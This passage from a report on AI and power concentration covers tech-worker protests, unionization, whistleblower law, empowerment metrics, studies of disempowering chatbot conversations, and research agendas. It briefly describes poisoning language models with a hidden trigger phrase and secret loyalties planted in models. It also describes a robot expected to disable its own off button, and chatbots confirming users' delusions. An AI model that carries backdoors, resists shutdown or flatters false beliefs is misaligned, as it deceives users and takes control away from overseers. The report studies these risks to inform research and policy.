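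A similar protest failed in 2026. Google had removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the total later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June. The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October, but the deal stayed in place.

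Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the staff's position was weaker because layoffs have made tech workers easier to ignore and because the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal. But TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* describes a much larger petition a few months later, so Google's staff could still organize and may have cared more about their jobs than about the contract.

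Google also had more to lose by giving in to the protest in 2026 than in 2018, when refusal meant losing one contract. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing them, so Google could have faced government retaliation if it had also refused. The protest might therefore have failed even if Google's engineers had been as hard to replace as before.

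Some Google and OpenAI employees tried to help Anthropic instead. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counts 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI who asked their companies to refuse contracts for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies also backed Anthropic in court.

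While at DeepMind, Alexander Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, tried to influence Google through its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), written under the name turntrout, he describes a petition in which more than 250 colleagues asked Dean to fight for limits on military use. Turner thought Dean was important enough to stop an unethical deal by threatening to leave. Dean signed the court brief, but Google made the deal anyway. Dean later left the company, although Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

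### When staff pressure works, and for whom

The most successful threat by AI workers returned Sam Altman to his job as OpenAI's chief executive. After the board fired him in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and Fortune (2023) credits it with ending the dispute. The staff met all three conditions, but they used their leverage against the board, which was supposed to check Altman. Many of them also expected to profit from a planned sale of shares.

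At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed the company to clarify its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the group $25 million. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group on June 1, although one of the group's operatives had called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say".

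Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven employees also gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. That is about 0.3% of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future had received by the end of June. In the fall, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million because the issue had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the employees with this change. Brockman's explanation fits that account, but Leading the Future kept his first donation.

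The effect of protest at Microsoft is harder to separate from other causes. During 2025, employees demanded that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted its 50th anniversary celebration in April and occupied its president's office in August, and Microsoft fired several of them. In September, it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian had published an investigation of those recordings seven weeks earlier, and Microsoft said this reporting had prompted its review. The protests probably made the story more embarrassing, but the company met only a small part of the employees' demand. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over an Israeli cloud contract, which it kept.

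### The attempt to unionize DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London want a union so they no longer have to rely on petitions. Their demands include restoring the 2018 pledge, creating an independent ethics body, and letting individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid, but staff outside the union did not vote. The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop improving products such as Gemini.

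In May, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On November 12, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A new law also gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will admit a third union, Prospect.

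Even a large majority might not get the staff what they want. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports the company's position that employees can negotiate over matters like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts they work on. British law largely supports Google, because a union that wins recognition through the committee can force an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but nothing else. To get a right of refusal, the staff would have to persuade Google that granting it would harm the company less than losing them.

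### Hollywood writers and Kenyan data workers

The best example of workers limiting their replacement by AI is the 2023 strike by about 11,500 Hollywood writers. They wanted higher pay, minimum staffing and limits on AI. The studios first responded to the AI proposal by offering annual meetings about technology. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer, not to force writers to use it, and to tell writers when material they were given came from AI.

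The writers already had a strong union, and in 2023 AI could not write a usable script by itself. Actors also went on strike in July, which stopped most of the remaining productions, so the writers may not have won these terms alone. The contract does not stop a studio from making fewer shows or hiring fewer writers.

Data workers in Kenya have organized from a much weaker position. In 2019 the contractor Sama fired Daniel Motaung, who had tried to organize its Facebook moderators. In 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated content or labeled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. By then Sama had decided to stop moderating for Facebook and dismiss about 260 people, and Facebook's owner, Meta, had turned to another contractor. Many of the moderators sued, and in 2024 a Kenyan appeals court ruled that Meta could face trial there. The workers gained a way to hold Meta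 responsible for how its contractors treat them, but they could not stop Meta from moving the work.

### Steering a model by changing its data

People can also put pressure on a company through the data they give it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose some freelancers want a job platform's software to list them under a better-paid skill. They all add the same rare symbol to their résumés and label themselves with that skill, so the software learns to connect the two. If the software always picks the most likely label in its training data, the group's success S, the chance that a résumé with the symbol gets the label they want, satisfies

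S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already look like the altered ones. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those résumés point to a different label. If the group is 1% of users, Δ is 1, and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the symbol, then S is at least 1 − 99 × 0.0001, or about 99%. If one in 100 contains it, the lower bound on S falls to 1%. A small group can therefore succeed if its symbol is rare enough in ordinary résumés.

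Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. Groups that made up less than 1% of the data could reliably get the label they wanted. Groups that could add the symbol but not change the labels needed to be larger.

Later work makes the method look harder. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a second collective reduced the first one's success by up to 75%. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several groups and relates their success to their sizes and how well their goals align. A company can also weaken a group's influence by accident if it trains with differential privacy, which protects people by limiting how much any one person's data can change a model. *Crowding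 Out The Noise* (2025) finds that this limit also reduces what a group can achieve.

Members also need to know their chances of success in advance, because altering their data may expose them to penalties. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that members normally can't observe the quantities in Hardt's formula, and develops guarantees they can estimate from their own data. It also suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) offers bounds that each group can calculate even if it knows only part of what the others are doing. The bounds held for models trained on artificial data and US Census data.

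A small share of the training data may be enough to influence a large language model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. But making a model fail is easier than getting its owner to treat people better. Anyone can also use these techniques, including businesses that pay for fake reviews, so companies have good reasons to filter out coordinated data whatever its purpose.

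### Bargaining over information

People can also withhold their data until an AI company agrees to terms. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their information and appoint trusted organizations to negotiate with AI companies. The negotiations could cover payment, reporting, and what companies may use models trained on the information for.

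Vincent and colleagues argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price toward zero. If 1,000 newspapers each supply 0.1% of the news a developer wants, one paper's refusal will hardly change the model, so the developer can offer each paper very little. If all 1,000 refuse together, the developer has to bargain or do without recent news. Vincent and colleagues worry that without such coordination, the gains from information will go to whoever has the most capital to exploit it.

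The main obstacle is antitrust law. An agreement by 1,000 competing newspapers on what to charge looks like price fixing, even if the buyer is far more powerful. American law generally exempts unions of employees, so screenwriters could bargain together, but it treats publishers and many freelancers as separate businesses. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for a "safe harbor", a rule stating which joint ventures are legal. They acknowledge that a cartel of workers could also harm a market, so a safe harbor would need limits.

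A legal agreement would still fail if developers could get the same information elsewhere. Vincent and colleagues recommend blocking unauthorized training, but it is hard to take back text that companies have already copied. Some authors have so far gained more from lawsuits than from bargaining. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated books. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so the case gave authors little control over future training.

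### Whether AI takes away the power to refuse

All of these groups lose leverage if AI can do their work, and AI developers are automating their own work especially fast. In October 2026 the news site Infobae reported that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. If Anthropic no longer needs programmers, it may no longer have to worry about their objections, much as a ruler with an automated army may not have to worry about objections from soldiers.

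Even when AI writes most of a company's code, how replaceable the staff are depends on how much of their remaining work, such as choosing goals and finding mistakes, other people or AI can take over. Suppose 100 engineers each direct AI systems that write 90% of their code, and 30 of them quit. If the other 70 have time to direct the extra systems, the company loses almost no output. If directing and checking the work already takes all of their time, the company loses 30% of its output, as it would have before AI. Each engineer who leaves may even take away more output than in the past.

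DeepMind's leading researchers still seem hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the lab has not had layoffs in years because it worries about losing people, although her evidence comes from union supporters. The supporters want to organize now, before companies can say that AI has made researchers replaceable too. The automation figures give employees a good reason to seek binding rights soon, but don't show that employees have already lost the ability to refuse.

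### Why whistleblowers matter more as staff numbers fall

One employee may be able to warn the public without the numbers a strike needs. Liguori could not change the Pentagon contract by resigning, but she also published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers from ever disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, the company now wants to amend that clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports wider frustration among London staff with legal limits on what they can say.

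OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when journalists revealed that departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the rule in May. In the "right to warn" letter, published in June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to allow criticism about risks, provide anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. The letter helped make whistleblowing part of the debate over AI law.

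California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopted some of these ideas. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other California law already protected employees who report illegal acts, so SB 53 matters most for reports of dangerous but legal activity.

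SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which could leave out an ordinary engineer who finds something alarming. It does not cover disclosures to the press, which the 2024 letter sought to protect. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI-assisted weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An employee who discovered that a chief executive had given a model a secret loyalty might be unable to show that this meets the definition.

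Automation also reduces the number of people who could give a warning. In the earlier example, a plot that needed 100 officials had only a 0.6% chance of staying secret. If AI did most of the work and only ten people had to know, each with the same 5% chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret about 60% of the time. Better legal protection for whistleblowers could offset part of this, unless the plot needed nobody except its leader. If protection raised each of the ten people's chance of speaking up to 20%, the plot would stay secret only about 11% of the time.

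## How to measure who gains and loses control

Income and market share measure a company's *resources*, but a measure of power also has to cover what people are able to do, whether they do it, and whether anyone can hold them to account. An AI company's income and market share could stay the same while it replaced every employee who might have exposed a plot by its chief executive. Similarly, a warehouse company might have the money to buy scheduling software and the ability to change every worker's hours overnight, but do so only before Christmas and have to justify each change to a union. Another company with the same income could differ in what it is able to do, how often it does it, and whom it answers to.

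*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating power as a stock of resources or reducing it to a single number. Market share is a tempting measure because analysts publish it regularly, while data on who could refuse an order are not published.

### Counting a person's options in bits

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of the ability to act, which they called *empowerment*. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

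empowerment = maximum of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the person observes afterward, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes the person can choose among.

Suppose a driver can choose among four distinct jobs on an app and always gets the one she picks. She has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. If the app assigns her a job regardless of her choice, she has 0 bits. If it grants her choice half the time and otherwise gives her one of the other three jobs at random, she has only about 0.2 bits, because the job she gets depends much less on her choice.

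*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains that empowerment combines influence over the world with the ability to perceive that influence. For instance, if a driver lowers her hidden rating by turning down jobs, this effect adds nothing to her empowerment score unless she can observe it.

Empowerment does not measure what the options are worth. An app that assigned the driver's jobs but let her pick one of 1,024 color schemes would give her 10 bits, five times as many as the app that let her choose her work. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this mismatch can grow without limit, so an AI assistant that maximized a user's empowerment might offer endless choices that serve none of the user's goals.

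They also examine how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, but this is a poor substitute for measuring whether the person attains it. An app that always sent the driver to the wrong job in a fixed pattern would score as well as one that worked, because the observer could still infer which job she had asked for. Someone who can reliably attain many different goals must have some empowerment, but having a lot of it doesn't guarantee that they attain anything they want.

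Empowerment also does not capture power over others. A dispatcher who can give each of 100 drivers any of four jobs has 200 bits of empowerment, but so does someone who can set each of 100 lamps to one of four brightness levels. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another. If the dispatcher could take away the driver's choice tomorrow, Pettit would say that he dominates her. But the calculation takes his behavior as given, so her score stays at 2 bits until he acts.

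### A measure that penalizes inequality

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could attain. They designed the measure as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase human power without guessing what anyone wants. If V is the probability that a person would attain a particular goal if they pursued it, their power W is

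W = log₂ (sum of V² over all possible goals)

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Two certain options give 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit, while two coin tosses, each with two possible results, give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Unlike Turner's POWER, W is in bits, so researchers can compare it directly with empowerment. If the driver's only possible goals are the four jobs, the two measures compare as follows.

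| What the app does | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's W |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives her the job she picks | 2 | 2 |
| Grants her choice half the time | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always assigns the same job | 0 | 0 |
| Assigns a job at random | 0 | −2 |
| Assigns the same job but offers 1,024 color schemes | 10 | 0 |

The new measure excludes the color schemes only because nobody listed them as goals. Whoever writes the list therefore affects the result, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

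To combine people's power into one measure, Heitzig and Potham add up 1/2^W for everyone, and the AI's reward falls as this sum rises. Suppose two workers can each choose between two shifts, so each has 1 bit of power (W = 1) and the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the first worker loses her choice, her W falls to 0 and her term rises to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however many options the second worker gains. They describe this as protecting a person's last binary choice. The AI adds up its reward over time, giving less weight to the distant future and penalizing plans that leave people with very little power in some periods.

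This protection can fail when more than one other person gains. With three such workers, the sum starts at 1.5. If one loses her choice and the other two gain a thousand options each, it falls to about 1.002, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that one person's last choice is safe from gains to k others only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1, which protects a worker's last choice against gains to only one other person. Protecting it against gains to 1,000 others would require a ξ of about 10. With ξ = 1, a ruler taking away everyone else's last choice would score very badly, but a majority doing the same to a minority might still count as an improvement.

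The experiment in the 2025 paper could not test how power would be divided among several people, because it involved only one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. That is encouraging for a helpful assistant, but Heitzig and Potham also expect some less welcome behavior. For example, the robot might disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.

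The 2026 paper states that it does not study people's ability to affect one another's power, which is the largest gap for this report's purposes. Researchers could use W to see whether warehouse workers now have fewer options, but they would need other evidence to show that the manager now controls the workers.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a simpler calculation that could use a company's own logs. It compares how often people achieve a goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. If 70% of workers who ask for a day shift get one, but 65% would get one if the software ignored all requests, then asking makes little difference. But workers may stop asking for shifts they never get, and they would then appear in the log to have modest goals that are usually met.

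### What conversations with chatbots reveal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as *situationally disempowered* if their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the main results concern the potential for these problems. A smaller model discarded irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in the rest from none to severe.

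The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about being followed. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

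Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The true rate of harm could also be higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

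Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, though this may be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their values. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor measure of whether people are losing control.

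The study provides little evidence about who gained power. Its definition deliberately concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered. The definition is closest to Lukes's account of how power shapes what people perceive and want, but Anthropic does not necessarily gain anything when Claude agrees with a user's delusion.

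Figures on how many people use AI are even harder to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that a programmer who has AI write all her code may not have lost any control that matters, and suggests adding interviews and other social science research. For instance, an interviewer could ask whether she can still reject the code.

### Testing whether assistants support human agency

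A benchmark can test many AI models on identical requests. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. It tests 25 models on six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behavior, an AI model wrote 500 simulated user messages, and another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies by deducting points from 10.

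Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' unusual values. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for keeping social boundaries, such as declining to be a user's boyfriend, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. All of the tested models are now at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

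To check o3's scores, 468 people scored 900 of the replies. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between a typical person and the average of the others was only 0.32, which suggests that people do not share a clear idea of what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

The benchmark and the study of real conversations both cover only the relationship between a user and an assistant. A chatbot could score perfectly on all six behaviors while its owner raised the price, read the conversations or cut off a critic's access.

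### Indices and the size of a decisive group

The Future of Life Institute has funded a broader attempt, a risk index of how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies. Its grant page, *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025), lists a recommended grant of $157,565. The project's leader, Keir Reid, has studied the threat of stable totalitarianism. He has since left the Cambridge group, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Keir Reid*. No finished index seems to be public yet.

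The index will need a narrower definition of power than the funder's. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which describes the grant program, says power could mean owning a decisive share of the world's resources, controlling what people see and hear, or firmly controlling political authority. Power in a country could easily become more concentrated in one of these senses and less in another.

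Kim and colleagues, who include Lazar, have designed an index that would compare the power of groups such as technology companies, governments and civil society. It would cover the sources of each group's power, the means of using it, the range of matters it affects, and how strong it is. They have not calculated the index, and they recommend that experts from the different groups choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. Focusing on power that groups actually use would make the index easier to build, but it could miss a company that gets its way because nobody dares to oppose it.

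*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) may offer the most useful new indicator from that year, which applies to individual decisions. Moon and Boudreaux measure power by *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and how many of their members are human.

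For example, any three members of a five-person board form a majority, so ten different groups of three can make a decision. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those groups is entirely human, and the other nine need at least one AI system's vote.

In a coup, an obedient AI army could reduce the smallest decisive group from several thousand soldiers and officials to the ruler alone. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for some decisions, including military ones. In a coup, the number of people involved would matter more than whether any were involved, since the ruler alone would meet a requirement for one human.

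Counting votes is not enough to measure control if AI sets the agenda. If a board's five human members choose freely among three proposals that an AI system picked, researchers would also have to record which proposals the system rejected. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control over the agenda as a separate way for people to lose agency, and it closely resembles Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision-making.

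### A scorecard for one workplace

Five questions cover much of what these measures leave out about a single deployment. In this invented example, a warehouse with 200 workers starts using software to set the weekly schedule, which a supervisor used to set.

| Question | Before: supervisor's schedule | After: software |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The supervisor, who fills every shift and does favors for friends | Head office, which wants the lowest labor cost |
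| Who can see the data? | Everyone can read the schedule on the wall | Workers see their own shifts; head office and the vendor see everyone's |
| Who can appeal? | Workers ask the supervisor, who changes 20 of 50 disputed shifts | Workers fill in a form, and head office changes 5 of 50 |
| Who can leave? | Most workers could find similar work within a month | The same |
| Who can switch it off? | The supervisor can write a new schedule that day | Only head office, after a week's notice to the vendor |

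The supervisor has most clearly lost power, since he no longer sets the goal, hears appeals or controls the schedule. Head office has gained power over both him and the workers. The workers have lost information and a fairly effective way to object, but they can quit as easily as before, so the software has probably not reduced the leverage this gives them. The company's income and market share might not change.

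The software could also help the workers. If it lets them swap shifts without permission, they gain some power-to and no longer need to be friends with the supervisor. The five questions don't cover this, so researchers should also count how often workers get the shifts they want. That count shows who benefits from the schedule but not who can change it. Kasy and Abebe's implied welfare weights have the same limitation.

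The contract should show who can change the software's goal or end the service, and the account settings show who can see what. To find out who can leave, researchers would have to follow people who quit and record how long they took to find work and what it paid.

### When a good score is misleading

People may have a right that they are afraid to use. If only two of 200 workers appeal in a year and both win, the success rate is 100%, but the other 198 may believe that anyone who complains gets fewer hours. Researchers could ask them confidentially whether they believe this, and compare the later hours of workers who appealed with those of similar workers who did not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about whole societies, where people could keep their formal authority after losing all real influence.

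Other kinds of power become visible only in a crisis. Head office has the right to switch off the scheduling software, but there may be nobody who remembers how to write a schedule for 200 people. It could check by running the warehouse without the software for a day. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary skills and knowledge. But no government can safely order its soldiers to arrest the opposition just to see whether they refuse, so evidence about coups will have to be less direct, such as the number of people an order has to pass through.

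Combining such different things into one number creates further problems. Suppose researchers give each answer on the scorecard 0, 1 or 2 points. A warehouse that workers can easily leave but cannot influence might get the same total as one where they have a strong union but no other employer nearby. Which warehouse ranked higher would then depend on which question researchers gave more weight. A total can also hide a loss of control, because points gained for better access to data could offset points lost for the removal of the off switch.

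Combining several measures into one score can hide differences between them. In HumanAgencyBench, Anthropic's models scored 59.5% for leaving important decisions to users and 25.1% for respecting their unusual values, while xAI's scored 17.8% and 52.0%. An average would hide that xAI's models resist users' requests too little when important decisions are involved, while Anthropic's resist too much when users have unusual values. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives equal weight to five dimensions when it scores countries. That choice is not neutral, because it assumes that a gain in any one dimension makes up for the same loss in another.

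Kim and colleagues still think a single index would be worth having, because figures like the Human Development Index have drawn governments' attention to more than income. They follow a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's research center that recommends testing how much an index depends on the weights given to its components. Publishing every component beside the total would let readers run this test themselves.

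Indices also tend to be out of date. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses country figures from 2023 and 2024 and notes that they predate many recent uses of generative AI. A two-year delay may not matter much for a slow change, such as a government's growing dependence on taxes from AI companies, but it would matter a great deal for a sudden one, such as the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in an evening.

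## What a research program centered on power would study

Several funders already support research on AI and power, but most cover only one side of the subject. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026, listed twelve priority areas, including detecting secret loyalties, making AI agents follow the law, and overseeing government use of AI. Grants were typically to be $100,000 to $2 million a year. The Future of Life Institute has awarded 13 grants from a program of up to $4 million, averaging at most about $308,000 each. Besides the risk index, it is funding datasets on who controls AI development, a review of surveillance laws, and a prototype that would let news organizations keep control of their content and charge AI companies for each query.

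AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) sets out a rival agenda. It asks whether a company like OpenAI should have so much unaccountable power, whatever the merits of ChatGPT, and it calls worker organizing the clearest path to protecting people and institutions. The two agendas overlap considerably, especially if AI Now's agenda is combined with the critical fairness scholars' interest in who sets an algorithm's goal.

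| Topic | Longview and Future of Life Institute | AI Now and critical fairness scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Monitoring of political opponents | Immigration enforcement, policing, personalized prices |
| AI in government | Loss of officials who could object | Cuts to services, decisions people can't contest |
| Work | Mass unemployment, governments that no longer need workers' taxes | Pay, monitoring, unions |
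| Company influence | Lobbying, secret arrangements with governments | Lobbying, monopoly, subsidies |
| Secret loyalties, law-following AI, command of autonomous weapons | Yes | Rarely |
| Climate, bias, research designed with affected people | Rarely | Yes |

The agendas conflict on data centers. Longview wants allied democracies to build many more, while AI Now published a toolkit in April 2026 to help state and local governments stop data center expansion. The funders' rules also keep the two sides apart. Longview asks applicants to avoid "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". The Future of Life Institute said it would probably reject projects that dismiss the rapid growth of AI's abilities, which could exclude researchers who share AI Now's view that artificial general intelligence is a myth. A program testing whether injustice and catastrophe are connected would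 need to study both, as the following four studies do.

### A staggered rollout of management software

The study of British Uber drivers had no comparison group. A company that introduces management software in stages could provide one. Suppose it has 60 warehouses, installs the software in 20 of them each year, and lets researchers choose the order at random. Until the last group gets the software, the researchers can compare the warehouses that have it with those that don't.

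Pay alone would not show whether workers lose leverage, so researchers would also record how often workers win grievances, whether they lose hours after refusing a shift, whether an outside job offer still gets them a raise, and how much of any increase in output goes to wages. If the share of grievances that workers win falls from 40% to 25% in the first 20 warehouses, and from 40% to 36% in those still waiting, the estimated effect is a loss of 11 percentage points (15 − 4).

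The company could also prevent managers at half of the sites from seeing the software's predictions about individual workers, such as who is likely to quit. If workers lose power only where managers can see the predictions, the employer's extra information is probably the reason. If they lose as much power everywhere, the more likely reason is that the software has made them easier to replace.

The power thesis would be in doubt if output rose while workers won as many grievances as before and kept their usual share of the gains. But the estimate would have to be precise, because a finding of no change with a 15-point margin of error is also consistent with an 11-point loss. The company should also negotiate with workers site by site, since a national agreement could hide differences between warehouses.

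### A yearly count of the people a state needs

Governments don't publish figures on how many people's cooperation they need. The closest official source in the United States is a list of federal uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says agencies are legally required to report their uses and listed 3,611, up from 1,757 a year earlier. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

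These counts are uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which would make the increase 69% instead of 105%. FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 uses, about 2,260% more than before, and quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who attributes the overall growth to better reporting, new uses "and also NASA". More importantly, each use counts once, whether it summarizes memos or replaces everybody who could refuse an order.

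A better count would start with about 20 things a state does, such as arresting an opposition leader, stopping a benefit, counting votes or taking a broadcaster off the air. Each year, researchers would estimate the minimum number of people who must knowingly cooperate for each one to happen, how many institutions those people work for, and how quickly someone could replace them. They could use laws, staffing records, software contracts and interviews with former officials. Two teams would make each estimate independently. The researchers would then compare functions agencies have automated with similar ones they have not.

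Historical data could show whether the number of people a ruler depends on affects how long the ruler stays in power. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 1,000 experts to estimate the size of the coalitions supporting roughly 2,000 regimes since 1789. A policy brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, reports that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions last longer, while narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups and defections. If AI can replace the people a ruler depends on, this pattern should weaken, and rulers with narrow support and automated police should last longer than similar rulers did in the past.

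Two results would count against the thesis. The number of necessary people might stay the same as AI spreads, perhaps because engineers and auditors replace clerks. Or narrow regimes might keep falling as often as before. The second result could take decades to establish because regimes rarely fall. It is also an imperfect test, because the coalition that supports a regime is not quite the same as the staff who carry out its orders. The yearly count of necessary people would be informative much sooner.

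### A map of who can change or shut down a model

Hall (2026) points out in *The Dictatorship Eval* that talking to the public version of a model can't reveal whether the head of an AI lab could change it at will. To find out, researchers could take 40 systems in use, ten each from benefits agencies, employers, police forces and armies. For each system, they would record who can alter the model, who can switch it off, who can block a change, and how long its users would need to replace it.

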